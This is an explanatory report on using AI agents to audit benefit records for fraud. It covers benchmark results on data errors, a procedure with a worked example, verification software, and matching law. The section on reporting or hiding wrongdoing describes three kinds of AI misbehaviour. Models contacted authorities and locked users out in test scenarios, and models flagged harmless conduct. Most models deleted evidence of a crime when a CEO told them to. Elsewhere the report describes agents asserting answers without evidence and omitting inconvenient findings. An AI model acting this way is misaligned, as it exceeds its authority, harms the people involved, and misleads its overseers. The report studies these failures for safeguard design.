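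Handling flawed data was the weakest area for every agent. DeepSeek did best, passing 29 of the 40 bad-data tasks, and Llama passed 13. In one task, the agents had to give India's current population, but the tool returned the 2011 census figure. Three of the five agents presented that figure as current, although the result included the year.

In AgentCheck, the correct response to an empty result was to treat it as missing information, not as a "no". GPT-4.1 mini and Llama each did this in only one of ten tasks. Misreading an empty result is especially dangerous in a fraud audit. An agent could search an employer database, find nothing and report that the claimant had invented a job, when the employer might have filed under a different name.

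Mazumder and Lia wrote the bad-data tasks themselves and regard their findings as a hypothesis, so the exact percentages matter less than the size of the gap. They also tried simple fixes on Llama. Retrying a failed request solved the timeouts completely, but no fix did much for stale data, since querying an outdated source again returns the same data.

*AgentGym2* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on realistic work, including 57 data-analysis tasks in which the agent had to explore, check and repair the data before answering. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did best among the proprietary models, with about 40 and 39 percent correct, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 12 percent. More of the failures arose in preparing the data, known as data wrangling, than in analyzing it. One model misread the cleaning instructions, removed every row missing the number of doctors, and got the final answer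 wrong.

### How much newer models have improved

Most of the models in RADAR, AgentCheck, AgentGym2 and the data-cleaning study date from 2024 or 2025 and are much weaker than Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which were among the strongest models in the second half of 2026. Tests of recent models mostly use other tasks, so they can't show how much of the 59-point drop in RADAR remains. These tests show large improvements but also some of the same kinds of mistakes.

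In *ArrivalBench*, Kothari (2026) asked 11 models to write programs that update a summary table as new records arrive. Nearly all the programs worked when the records arrived once and in order. Kothari then delivered the same records late, twice or out of order, as real systems often do. Among the programs that had passed the ordinary test, the share that now gave a wrong answer without any warning was 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 17 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 48 percent for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. The most common weakness was counting repeated records more than once. In benefit records, this could make one payment look like two claims for the same benefit.

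Agents also guess what fields mean. Zhang and Branson (2026), in *Neurodata Without Boredom*, asked agents to convert eight neuroscience datasets to a common format, using the original paper and code as a guide. In early attempts, the agents often guessed the meaning of a field from its name and skipped basic checks, such as whether the number of trials matched the paper. The researchers therefore wrote detailed instructions that required these checks, but only 11 of 48 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 passed every automatic test of the finished dataset.

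Claude Opus 5 did much better, averaging 91 percent under revised instructions, but some of its converted datasets still contained errors. The datasets were also better documented than many government files.

AI agents' consistency is improving more slowly than their ability. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 completed 91 percent of general tasks at least once in three attempts, but 75 percent in all three. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 84 and 63 percent. An agency that ran the same fraud audit twice might therefore get two different lists of suspects. Across the models tested, when agents failed a task all three times, it was most often because they acted on an assumption without reading the data they had been given.

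Two models can be equally accurate but make different kinds of mistakes. *NIBench* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra judge whether brain-imaging data supported a set of scientific claims. Each was right 73.1 percent of the time. GPT-6 Astra was too cautious in 22 cases and too certain in seven, while Opus 5.5 was too certain more often than too cautious. An agency auditing for fraud would need to know which mistake a model tends to make, as well as its overall accuracy, because an overly cautious model would miss fraud and an overly certain one would make false accusations.

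### Facts that are not in the table

A fraud audit can be harder than a RADAR task because the deciding fact may be in an old memo or a clerk's memory, whereas RADAR's designers made sure that a model could find the right answer in the table. State employees knew, for example, that an impossible birth date could mark a pseudo claim, but an auditor could not have learned this from the date alone.

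*Era by Eon* (2026) comes closer to this situation. It tested agents on eight questions whose answers depended on hidden company knowledge. In the better of two setups, Claude Fable 5.1 answered correctly in 18 of 24 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 13. On a question involving conflicting amounts, Fable 5.1 was right in all six of its runs across both setups, while the other agents were right in only one of their 30 runs. The strongest models can work out some of this hidden knowledge.

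All six of Fable 5.1's wrong answers in that setup came from two questions, which it failed every time. Running it again would have produced the same mistakes, and an agency might take the matching answers as confirmation.

Agents can also fail because they lack specialist knowledge. In *DSGym*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) attributed more than 80 percent of the failures they examined on scientific data tasks to misunderstood concepts in the field or misuse of its specialist software. Similarly, an agent auditing benefit records might mistake a widow's payments for money going to a dead man if it doesn't know that a state can pay her on her late husband's record.

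There has been less testing on fraud itself. *AuditFraudBench* (2026) tested models on company accounts from cases in which the US securities regulator had taken action. The models struggled to combine the figures with what managers had written about them, and larger models were not consistently better. The companies had published long explanations of their results, whereas a benefits file contains far less about why someone gave a particular answer.

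Most of these tests also have a definite answer, but in many audits the correct answer would be that the records are inconclusive. In RADAR, a model can leave out a row it can't repair, but an agency still has to decide what to do about the person in that row.

### When the instructions suggest the answer

Asking an agent to "find the fraud in these records" implies that fraud exists and that a good answer will contain some, unlike asking it to "explain what is unusual in these records". An agent that finds no fraud may appear to have failed, even if the records contain none.

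Experiments on scientific data suggest that AI agents can give an expected answer without the evidence for it. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), researchers removed the data that agents running on Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol needed to answer a question. The agents still gave the expected answer in most runs, although they usually noticed that the data was missing. Their average confidence fell from 90 to 69 out of 100, and they still reported that the data fully supported their answer in only 16 percent of runs.

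Some of those answers were probably correct, because a model can learn in training which gene marks a certain type of cell. Similarly, when Nie and colleagues withheld the data files from three existing tests, agents still answered many questions correctly. Background knowledge is useful in biology, but an agent can't use it to determine whether a particular claimant lied. An agent that has learned that pandemic unemployment programs had a lot of fraud could use that belief in place of missing data.

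Instructions can also make agents more careful. When Dutta and colleagues warned the models that tables might be damaged, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 79 to 84 percent and GPT-5.4's from 65 to 74 percent. In Kothari's study, altered instructions fixed the problem in five of seven tests, but in one case a warning mostly changed the kind of failure. Claude Sonnet 5's silent errors fell from 48 to 11 percent, while its crashes rose from 9 to 37 percent. This would still be an improvement for an audit, because crashes are easier to notice than false findings.

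None of these experiments included an instruction to look for fraud, so they can't show how many extra accusations one would produce. Researchers could test this directly and fairly easily by giving agents records whose anomalies have known innocent explanations, telling half the agents to find fraud and giving the rest a neutral instruction, and counting the false findings in each group. They could also test whether adding a sentence about placeholders and missing data cancels the effect.

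### The Veterans Affairs contracts

The best-documented government case involved a contract review rather than a search for fraud. In June 2025, ProPublica reported that Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer on the DOGE team, had written a program that used a language model to review contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The model's task was to label contracts "munchable" if the department could cancel them. The program followed a fixed script rather than choosing its own queries as an agent would.

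The program gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or roughly 2,500 words. Important details often come later in a long contract. The model also had to consider whether the department's own staff could do the work, but the instructions didn't describe what the staff could do, so it had to guess.

The model put the value of more than 1,000 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. An agent or an employee who counted how often each value appeared would have noticed the error immediately. ProPublica described the program's models as outdated. A stronger model would probably have read the amounts more accurately, but it still couldn't have read the pages that the program left out.

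The program marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable". Lavingia told ProPublica that he would never recommend that anyone run his code and simply follow its output. The department said its staff reviewed the contracts before making decisions. ProPublica identified at least two dozen marked contracts that the department had since canceled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. That doesn't prove the program caused the cancellations, because staff might have chosen the same contracts without it. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the department's inspector general to investigate.

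### Reporting or hiding suspected wrongdoing

An agent that suspects fraud may also act on that suspicion. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model's safety tests, reported that the model sometimes contacted outsiders about apparent wrongdoing. This happened in artificial scenarios that gave the model access to email or a command line and instructions to act boldly. In one, it found what looked like falsified clinical-trial data and emailed the US Food and Drug Administration. In others, it locked users out of computer systems. Anthropic advised users to be careful with such instructions.

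In those scenarios, the evidence of wrongdoing was usually strong. A data artifact can look like equally strong evidence to someone who doesn't know its origin. If an agent with email access had seen the missing death dates in the Social Security file, it could have reported millions of cases of fraud to the police or the press before anyone at the agency could explain why the dates were missing.

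Later tests give some reason to worry that AI agents will see wrongdoing where there is none. In October 2025, Anthropic published Petri, a tool that uses AI to test other models in simulated situations. Some models tried to report plainly harmless conduct, such as a company putting sugar in candy or releasing clean water into the ocean. They seem to have responded partly to details such as secret documents and complicit managers, and not only to whether anyone had done harm.

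Agents can also make the opposite mistake. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) told 16 models to monitor messages at an invented company, obey its chief executive and protect its profits. The messages showed that the chief executive had injured an employee who had found evidence of fraud and planned to tell the authorities. The chief executive then asked the agent to delete the employee's messages.

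Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times with each model. Twelve of the 16 models deleted the evidence in at least one run, for a total of 105 of the 160 runs. GPT-4.1, Grok 3 and Mistral Large deleted it every time, after reasoning openly about the crimes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 never deleted it, though they usually refused without trying to get help. GPT-5.2 refused and tried to get help for the employee in all ten runs.

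Newer models were not reliably better. Gemini 3 Pro came out within weeks of GPT-5.2 but deleted the evidence in nine of ten runs. The difference probably comes more from how each company trains its models than from their general ability. All 16 models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so the results can't show what the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

The scenario was about hiding a crime, but an AI agent working for a government could face a milder version of the same pressure. An agency might tell an agent to maximize recoveries, and the agent might find that many of the overpayments were the agency's own mistakes. An agent that puts its instructions first might leave that finding out of its report. Savings targets put similar pressure on officials in Robodebt and the Dutch benefits division.

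### How agents could outperform human auditors

Most of these findings concern agents' mistakes, but human auditors make them too. Michigan withdrew 44 percent of the fraud findings in cases it had referred to investigators. In Kothari's study, four working engineers wrote programs that failed when records arrived out of order, which the models usually handled well.

The best argument for agents is that they could run every cross-check on every record, which people rarely have time to do. In HMRC's child benefit review, an agent with access to payroll data could have run the check that the temporary staff couldn't, before HMRC suspended any payments. Where the law allowed, it could also have compared ferry bookings, school records and doctors' appointments, and noted which cases the records couldn't settle.

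Some evidence suggests that language models can cut false alarms. *AuditCopilot* (2025) tested methods for finding 50 suspicious entries in an artificial ledger of 5,000. Standard rule-based tests found all 50 but also flagged 942 normal entries, so only about 5 percent of their flags were right. The best language model, a small one from Mistral, found 48 and raised 12 false alarms, so 80 percent of its flags were right. Other small models did considerably worse, and one raised 685 false alarms. An artificial ledger is much tidier than a real one, and the study didn't compare the models with human auditors.

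Extra checks help much less if they all make the same mistakes. In *Taxi* (2026), four agents sorted 2,737 warnings from software that looks for security flaws. As in a fraud review, many of the warnings were false alarms, in this case 89 percent. All four agents were wrong about the same 574 warnings, compared with about 120 expected if their errors had been unrelated. Some warnings may have been hard for every agent, and some of the benchmark's answers may be wrong. Still, an agency that asked four agents to review a claimant and treated their agreement as four separate opinions would be far too confident.

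An agent's advantage over a human auditor depends largely on how many independent records it can access and whether someone has told it they exist.

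## Checks on an agent's analysis before it reports fraud

An agency can require an AI agent to test innocent explanations before it reports fraud. The 2023 audit of missing death dates in Social Security records did this by comparing the records with payments, earnings and other death files before drawing a conclusion. An agent could do much of this work, but people would need to answer the questions that can't be resolved from a database.

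### What auditors accept as evidence

Auditors of US federal, state and local programs follow GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024). Under its chapter on evidence, *Requirements*, they must gather enough evidence to persuade a knowledgeable person that their findings are reasonable. The evidence must also be relevant, valid and reliable, and a large volume doesn't make up for weakness on those points. In a database audit, one query can return millions of rows, but twenty million blank death fields are no better evidence of payments to the dead than a single blank field.

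The standards divide a finding into criteria, condition, cause and effect. In a benefits audit, the criteria are the program's rules, the condition is what happened, the cause is why it departed from the rules, and the effect is usually the money lost. A fraud finding depends mainly on the cause, but an anomaly in a table establishes the condition at most.

### The procedure

Several of these steps come from GAO's *Assessing Data Reliability* (2019), a guide for auditors who use other organizations' data. An agent should complete all eight before it reports an anomaly as possible fraud:

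1. Profile the field. The agent counts blanks, zeros and repeated values, and breaks the counts down by office and date of entry. If thousands of identical values arrived on one day, software probably created them.
2. Read the data dictionary and change history. These may show that a code changed its meaning or that a conversion rewrote old entries. GAO also advises auditors to request the query code behind any extract they receive, so that they can check whether it selected the right records.
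3. List the innocent explanations. The list should consider how staff recorded the data, what period each record covers, whether a match joined two strangers, and whether a rule allows the payment.
4. State what each explanation predicts, and what fraud predicts. The agent should write this down before it sees more results, because it is easy to invent an explanation that fits results already in hand.
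5. Run the query that separates the explanations. If fraud and an innocent explanation predict the same result, the agent needs different data.
6. Confirm that the agency paid money. An approved claim or a scheduled payment isn't enough. The agent should look for completed payments and subtract anything the recipient returned.
7. Ask the people who run the database. GAO's sample questions include whether anyone modifies values to protect confidentiality or for other purposes. Asking states this about the impossible birth dates in their unemployment claims would probably have uncovered the pseudo claims.
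8. Check a random sample against source documents, such as signed applications and payslips.

Profiling the data, reading the documentation, interviewing staff and tracing records to their sources are established audit practice. The Social Security auditors also checked for payments. Listing rival explanations with their predictions is ordinary scientific reasoning, but GAO's guide doesn't list it as a separate step, so requiring an agent to complete such a list in writing is a proposal. Making all eight steps compulsory is also a proposal, because GAO lets auditors choose the steps that suit the audit.

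### An invented anomaly

Suppose an agent audits a state's rent-assistance program for 2025. It uses Social Security numbers to match the program's database with state payroll records. For 40,000 households, the program's wages field contains zero, but payroll records list wages for someone in the home. If the agent stopped there, it might report that 40,000 households were hiding a job.

The agent profiles the wages field first and finds no blanks, which is odd for a field that many households would leave empty. Of the 40,000 zeros, 26,000 were last changed on Saturday, March 15, 2025. The change history shows that the program moved to new software that weekend and the conversion replaced blanks with zeros. According to the data dictionary, the program calculates payments from a separate total-income field.

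The agent then writes down four explanations and a prediction for each:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The conversion turned a blank into a zero | Total income is high enough to include the wages |
| The person worked at a different time of year | All the wages fall in quarters without assistance |
| The payroll record belongs to a stranger | The name and birth date both differ |
| Someone hid a job | The identity matches, wages and assistance fall in the same quarter, and total income is too low to include the wages |

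One query can sort the households:

```
SELECT CASE
         WHEN total_income >= payroll_wages
           THEN 'wages probably counted'
         WHEN wage_quarters_with_assistance = 0
           THEN 'worked at another time'
         WHEN name_matches = 0 AND birth_date_matches = 0
           THEN 'probably a stranger'
         ELSE 'unexplained'
       END AS explanation,
       COUNT(*) AS households
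FROM matched_households
GROUP BY explanation;
```

The agent's analysis finds 23,000 households whose wages the program probably counted, 6,500 in which the person worked at another time, 3,000 in which the wages probably belong to a stranger, and 7,500 that remain unexplained. Those 7,500 match what fraud would look like in the data, but they may also have innocent explanations that the agent didn't think of.

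Payment records show that 500 of the 7,500 households received no money because their landlords withdrew. The other 7,000 received $35 million. That is an upper limit on the overpayment, since most of these households would have qualified for some assistance even with the wages included.

The agent asks the program's staff about the remaining cases. A manager explains that the wages of live-in carers don't count as household income. The agent finds the written rule and the code for carers. It then identifies 2,000 households in which a registered carer earned all the wages, which leaves 5,000 cases.

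Staff draw 200 of the 5,000 at random and compare the applications with payslips:

| Result | Households |
|---|---|
| The claimant signed a statement denying a job that payslips confirm | 12 |
| The program overpaid because of an error by the claimant or the office | 58 |
| There was no overpayment | 122 |
| The file is missing | 8 |

Most of the 122 cases had wages and assistance in the same quarter but in different months, which quarterly data couldn't show. In several of the 58 cases, the claimant had reported the job but the office never entered it.

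### Estimating precision from the sample

For this calculation, count the 12 signed denials as confirmed fraud, although a court or other adjudicator would have to make the actual decision. The estimated precision is then 12/200, or 6 percent. A different random sample would have given a slightly different figure, so the agent should report a confidence interval. The Wilson interval works well when the share is small:

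```
center = (p + z²/(2n)) / (1 + z²/n)
margin = z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) / (1 + z²/n)
```

Here *p* is 0.06, *n* is 200 and *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. The center is 0.068 and the margin is 0.034, so the interval runs from about 3.5 to 10.2 percent, or about 170 to 510 cases of fraud among all 5,000 households. Intervals calculated this way contain the true share in about 95 percent of samples.

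The eight missing files add uncertainty that the formula doesn't cover. If all eight were fraud cases, there would be 20 cases in 200, and the upper end of the interval would rise to 14.9 percent, or about 750 households. The calculation also works only for a random sample. If the agent had picked the 200 most suspicious households, the result would be little help in estimating fraud among the other 4,800.

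Some of the 35,000 households that dropped out earlier could have committed fraud too. For example, a household with a large pension could have a total income higher than the wages it was hiding. Staff should sample this group as well. If they checked 200 households and found no fraud, up to 1.5 percent of the group, or 525 households, could still be fraudulent at 95 percent confidence. That is more than the 300 fraud cases the first sample suggests are in the unexplained group, so the agency would need a larger sample before claiming to have found most of the fraud.

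### How to word the result

The agent could report the anomaly like this:

> We found 40,000 households with no wages in the rent-assistance database but some wages in state payroll records. For 35,000 of them, we found a likely innocent explanation or no payment. We checked a random sample of 200 of the other 5,000 against applications and payslips. Twelve showed signs of fraud, which suggests about 170 to 510 such cases among the 5,000. Eight files in the sample were missing, and if those also involve fraud, the total could be as high as 750. Another 58 households in the sample received too much because of errors. We don't know which of the 4,800 unchecked households received too much, and this match alone is not a reason to stop anyone's payments.

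GAO's guide lets auditors judge data sufficiently reliable, not sufficiently reliable, or of undetermined reliability for a particular purpose. In a 2017 audit of duty-free cigarette sales near the Mexican border, GAO examined 18,504 export records. Many listed prices were far too low to be believable, and the median price often doubled or halved from one year to the next. GAO judged the records reliable enough to show whether stores had filed the required information, but not to measure the quantity or value of cigarettes sold. An agent should also be able to conclude that records are reliable for one purpose but not for another.

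### Software that blocks defective evidence

An agent may skip steps that its instructions include. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pointed out in their survey of data agents, *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists*, that an analysis can finish without an error message and still rest on a false assumption. In several 2026 papers, researchers therefore tested separate software that checks the agent's work. These checkers are research prototypes, and none were tested on benefit records.

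*SARC-DQ* (Besanson, 2026) tested a gate that inspects evidence just before an agent acts on it. The gate reads a record's metadata, such as its age, source and version. It can block the action, pass the case to a person or replace the value with a trusted one. In the experiment, agents ordered stock at given prices, some of which had defects that the price itself didn't reveal, such as being out of date.

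Stronger models did no better at noticing these defects. Claude Haiku 4.5 placed a significantly wrong order in 60 percent of cases, and the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 did so in 62 percent. None of the four Claude models tested explicitly flagged a data problem. The agents couldn't see the metadata, so the stronger models had no more information than the weaker ones.

Besanson described the gate's effect with an upper limit on the share of actions that go wrong:

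```
without the gate: ε × ρ
with the gate:    ε × ρ × (1 − d × s)
```

Here *ε* is the probability that the evidence is defective, *ρ* is the highest probability that a defect leads to a wrong action, *d* is the probability that the gate detects the defect, and *s* is the probability that it then substitutes a good value. If 5 percent of records are defective and 60 percent of those lead to wrong actions, the limit is 3 percent. A gate with *d* and *s* both at 90 percent would reduce that limit to about 0.6 percent.

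The gate's performance depended on whether it had a rule for the defect. It caught all 100 out-of-date records and all 100 with a changed schema, while a checker that used only the data values caught none of them. But the gate missed every silent change of unit and every wrong value that looked plausible. Besanson had predicted that it would recover at least 80 percent of the financial losses, but overall it recovered none, mainly because unit changes caused most of the losses.

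In a benefits agency, a gate like this could stop an agent from treating someone as a noncitizen because of a field that nobody has updated since 1998. It would catch a monthly income stored as an annual one only if someone had written a rule for that. Automatically replacing a doubtful value also seems riskier in a benefits record than in a stock order, so the gate should probably pass such cases to staff. The experiment tested models from one company on a single task with planted defects, and the gate was less effective when the metadata was damaged.

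### Software that rejects bad queries

A query can run without errors and still be wrong. For example, an agent might search for people with the status "deceased" in a table that uses the code "D", get no results and conclude that nobody has died. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents a runtime, the software in which an agent's operations run, that is designed to catch such mistakes. It is called RADAR but is unrelated to the benchmark of that name.

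The agent has to submit each operation in a fixed form that names its inputs and settings. The runtime records each operation and its result so an auditor can retrace the work, and it rejects some operations that conflict with what it has already recorded. It would reject the search for "deceased" if it had a complete list of the status codes, but would allow it with only a partial list, because the value might appear in a row nobody has looked at. It also rejects some accidental joins, such as combining two five-row tables without specifying which rows match, which would produce 25 rows.

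Yan and colleagues compared the runtime with DS-STAR, an earlier data-analysis agent, on 1,054 tasks, using the same language model for both. The runtime made 289 silent errors, meaning wrong answers with no sign of failure, compared with 405 for DS-STAR. When the researchers switched off the runtime's checks and feedback, it made 377.

But 289 silent errors in 1,054 tasks is far too many for an unsupervised fraud audit. The most common kind, choosing the wrong data or the wrong part of it, fell only from 17.6 to 15.6 percent of delivered answers, while errors in combining or reshaping data fell from 12.4 to 3.7 percent. The runtime can check whether a code exists, but usually not whether the agent chose the right people to count.

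### Checking that the query supports the claim

*Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes checking whether the computation behind an answer matches the question. Before running a query, the agent writes an "execution contract" that lists the tables, filters, joins and calculations it plans to use. The full standard requires the recorded computation to be explicit, executable, consistent with the schema, faithful to the request, repeatable, consistent with the final answer, and open to audit.

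Such a check could have helped with the table of 150-year-olds that Musk posted. A contract for the claim "Social Security is paying these people" would have to include payment records, so a query that used only the Numident would fail it.

Dutta and Moharir gave Claude Haiku 4.5 100 database questions under three sets of instructions. It answered 20 to 24 correctly under each set, but 46 to 59 percent of those correct answers came from queries that failed the checks. For example, a query might leave out a filter that made no difference to the current data, and could then give a wrong answer after the next update.

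The percentages are uncertain because there were few correct answers. With the plainest instructions, 11 of 20 failed (95 percent interval, 31.5 to 76.9 percent). The contract had the lowest failure rate, but the intervals overlap too much to show that it helped. The checker also sometimes rejected a valid query because it was written differently from the reference answer.

A fraud audit has no reference answer to compare the agent's result with. The software could still check that the query matches the agent's own contract, which states whom the agent counted and what it measured, but a person would have to decide whether the contract matches the accusation. Checking the contract is probably easier than reading the code, because the contract has this information in one place.

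### Adding more agents

An agency might instead give each step to a specialized agent. *Exploring Agentic Approaches for Data Issue Detection and Repair in AI-Assisted Visualization* (Kashireddy, Fariha and Jasim, 2026) tested this on 100 emergency-call records with five planted problems. One agent looked for problems, a second reviewed them, a third planned repairs, a fourth made them and a fifth checked the results. The study compared these five agents with a single agent, using GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

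The team did not consistently do better. It helped GPT-4o and GPT-4 fill in a missing value, but neither arrangement repaired a misplaced comma that had shifted values into the wrong columns, or a location that contradicted its coordinates. Splitting the work made it easier to see where a failure began. In one run, the final reviewer noticed that the repair agent had removed a corrupted ZIP code by deleting the whole row, which in a benefits file could be a person's claim.

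The study is small, with only one example of each problem, and it used older models, but its explanation probably applies more widely. Kashireddy and colleagues concluded that passing work between agents did not supply the missing evidence. If no agent knows that carers' wages don't count, calling the program's manager will help more than getting a fifth agent's opinion.

### Planting artifacts and frauds in a copy of the database

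An agency can measure an agent's mistakes before using it on real people. Staff make a secure copy of the database and remove or disguise the names. They then plant known artifacts, such as placeholder birth dates, converted codes and duplicate payments, along with known frauds based on cases that courts or other adjudicators have decided. Staff don't tell the agent which records they have changed.

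Suppose staff plant 1,000 artifacts and 200 frauds. The agent reports 40 of the artifacts as fraud and finds 150 of the frauds:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False accusations | 40 of 1,000 | 4% |
| Missed frauds | 50 of 200 | 25% |
| Precision in the test | 150 of 190 | 79% |

The 79 percent precision depends on the mix that staff chose. If only 1 percent of the anomalies in the real database were fraud, the same agent's precision would be about 16 percent. The agency should judge the agent by its rates of false accusations and missed frauds, and combine them with a realistic base rate to predict its precision. The agency should also set the acceptable limits before it sees the results.

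The copy will also contain real frauds and artifacts that nobody has identified, so a report outside the planted cases isn't necessarily a false accusation. Staff should score the agent only on the planted cases and investigate its other reports separately. Some planted cases should be impossible to settle from the database, to test whether the agent says it can't tell.

Staff should run the test several times, because agents can give different answers to the same question. They should repeat it after any change to the model, its instructions or the schema, since even renaming a field could make a previously reliable agent misread it. Researchers already use planted errors to evaluate agents, but requiring a government's AI agent to pass such a test before a fraud audit is a proposal.

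A serious weakness of planted tests is that staff can plant only the artifacts they know about. An agent could pass every test and then misread a code whose meaning everyone has forgotten, so random checks against source documents would still be necessary after deployment.

### Is the procedure too slow?

The early steps are mostly queries and reading, which an agent can do quickly. Reviewing documents is slower, but sampling keeps it manageable. At an hour per file, one person would need about five weeks to review the 200 files in the example and about 20 years to review all 40,000.

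For audits with very short deadlines, GAO suggests questioning knowledgeable staff, reading earlier audits and testing the most important fields for obvious errors. These checks are much better than nothing, but a report based only on them should present its results as flags for further review. If an agent finds what looks like an active fraud ring, it can alert investigators immediately, as long as it tells them which checks are incomplete.

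Skipping the checks may not save time. Thomas warned that if an AI tool makes too many errors, staff could spend more time finding them than the tool saves.

### What if the documentation is missing?

An old system's data dictionary may be lost and the paper applications destroyed. Staff can sometimes work out what a field meant from blank copies of old forms, the program's code or backups, or by asking retired employees. If the source documents no longer exist, GAO advises auditors to rely more heavily on data tests and on the system's controls, such as limits on who could enter or change data.

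Sometimes this will leave the reliability of the data undetermined. Auditors can still use such data in limited ways if they explain the problem. For example, an agent could report that 3,000 records contain an unknown code and recommend that the agency find out what it means, but it shouldn't report 3,000 suspected frauds. Missing documentation is the agency's failure, and an auditor can infer very little from it about the honesty of the people in the records.

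### Could officials explain away real fraud?

An agent that accepted every explanation from officials would be easy to fool, because officials may want to protect their program, their colleagues or themselves. GAO warns in its guide that information from officials may be biased, and in its standards it tells auditors to assume neither that managers are dishonest nor that their honesty is beyond question. Evidence from a knowledgeable and unbiased third party is generally more reliable than evidence from the audited program's managers.

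The agent should therefore treat an official's explanation as another prediction to test. In the rent-assistance example, it accepted the manager's account of carers' wages only after finding the written rule and the matching codes. The Labor Department's inspector general similarly objected that Michigan's estimate of its pseudo claims came without evidence.

If employees may be involved in the fraud, the agent shouldn't send the suspicious cases to the office that approved them. It can ask that office general questions about what the fields mean, and have the inspector general's staff compare individual files with bank records and other evidence that the office doesn't control.

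## Checks between a fraud finding and action against a person

An agent that has tested every innocent explanation will still be wrong about some people, so an agency needs further checks before it stops a payment or demands money back. US federal law has required some of these checks since 1988, but it exempts many of the audits an agent might run.

### The US rule on computer matching

The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 added a rule to the Privacy Act, which is in the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* title, at 5 U.S.C. 552a(p). It applies when a computer comparison of different agencies' records suggests that someone isn't entitled to a federal benefit. The agency may not suspend, reduce or end the payments, or take other adverse action, until it has done the following:

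1. Independently verified the information.
2. Given the person a notice that states its findings and explains how to contest them.
3. Waited until the program's response period ends, or 30 days if the program has none.

Independent verification means investigating and confirming the specific facts used against the person. For income or assets, the agency has to confirm the amount, whether the person could use the money, and when the person had it. Robodebt's averaged income would have failed the check on timing. The check on whether the person could use the money protects, for example, a woman whose name is on her elderly father's bank account only so that she can pay his bills.

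Ortiz (2022), in *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act*, quotes a House committee as explaining that nobody should lose a benefit simply because a match produced their name as a "raw hit". The committee wanted a person involved and reasonable steps taken to check that the information was accurate, complete and timely.

In practice, verification can be much less thorough. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General, one way the agency verifies outside data is by comparing it electronically with the Numident. Software can then adjust some payments automatically. Suppose a state death report mistakenly carries a living woman's name, birth date and Social Security number. The report will match her record perfectly, which confirms whom it names but not that she is dead. To confirm the death, someone would have to contact her or check with whoever reported it.

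An agency's Data Integrity Board, a panel of senior officials that oversees matching, can waive verification only if the information is limited to the person's identity and the amount of benefits the other agency paid. The board must also have a high degree of confidence that the information is accurate. According to Ortiz, the White House budget office proposed guidance on this in 1991 and never published a final version. Even with a waiver, the agency has to send the notice and wait. It can act sooner if waiting could threaten public health or safety, but the rule has no similar exception for losing money.

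The rule applies equally to an agent that acts and one that only recommends action. Before an official stops a payment because of a match, the agency must verify the information, whether a person or an agent suggested stopping it.

### Audits that the rule doesn't cover

Several kinds of audit fall outside the legal definition of a matching program:

- An agency can compare its own files with each other. Social Security could have an agent compare the Numident with its payment records and act against beneficiaries without following this rule.
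- Inspectors general are exempt, and so are agencies working with them on an audit or investigation, under another section of the U.S. Code.
- The Department of Health and Human Services, which runs Medicare, is exempt when it looks for fraud, waste and abuse.
- Some tax matches are exempt, as are matches by criminal investigators who have already opened a case on a named person.

Ortiz added that the law doesn't apply to matches involving private companies' data, and that agencies disagree about which methods of comparison it covers. The text is unclear on whether looking up a single record counts, which matters because an agent might check people one at a time where older software compared two whole files. The Privacy Act protects only citizens and permanent residents, so someone with a work visa has no rights under it.

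People in exempt audits still have a constitutional right to due process and any protections their program provides. But the chance of a false match doesn't depend on which agency owns the second database. An agency using an AI agent should therefore apply the same three steps to every audit that could harm someone, exempt or not.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The verification rule still applies despite a recent effort to make matching easier. In March 2025, President Trump ordered the Treasury, in *Protecting America's Bank Account Against Fraud, Waste, and Abuse*, to waive written matching agreements where the law allowed. *Preventing Improper Payments and Protecting Privacy Through Do Not Pay* (Vought, 2025) set out the terms of a four-year waiver for agencies and states that use the Treasury's Do Not Pay service to check payments. They must still verify the information, notify the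 person and allow time to respond.

A normal matching agreement lasts up to 18 months, with a possible one-year renewal, and must include an estimate of savings and any assessments of the records' accuracy. Under the waiver, agencies sign a simpler data-sharing agreement that doesn't have to include either. Accuracy assessments would help an agent, for example by showing that a source had tested its death dates and found 2 percent of them wrong. Agencies could still include these assessments voluntarily.

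Matching under the waiver is already growing. In May 2026, the Treasury announced that it would compare records from about 40 of its programs with Do Not Pay until September 2029, according to NACo's *Treasury publishes new Do Not Pay matching program notice*. The Congressional Research Service's *Centralizing Access to Data to Prevent Improper Payments* (2026) explains that Do Not Pay doesn't stop payments automatically and that a match doesn't necessarily make someone ineligible.

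### The European Union

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as ending a benefit. A country can authorize such decisions by law, but it has to protect people's rights and interests.

An agency might not avoid Article 22 just by having an official sign off on an agent's recommendation. In a case before the EU's Court of Justice, SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores, argued that it only supplied scores and that banks made the decisions. The court ruled in December 2023 that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, an agent's recommendation could count as the decision if officials almost always follow it.

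The EU's AI Act classes systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The authority must assign oversight to people who have the necessary training and authority and who can disregard the system's output. It must also keep logs, tell those affected that it is using the system, and assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, but not if they profile people, which an agent assessing individual claimants for fraud almost certainly would.

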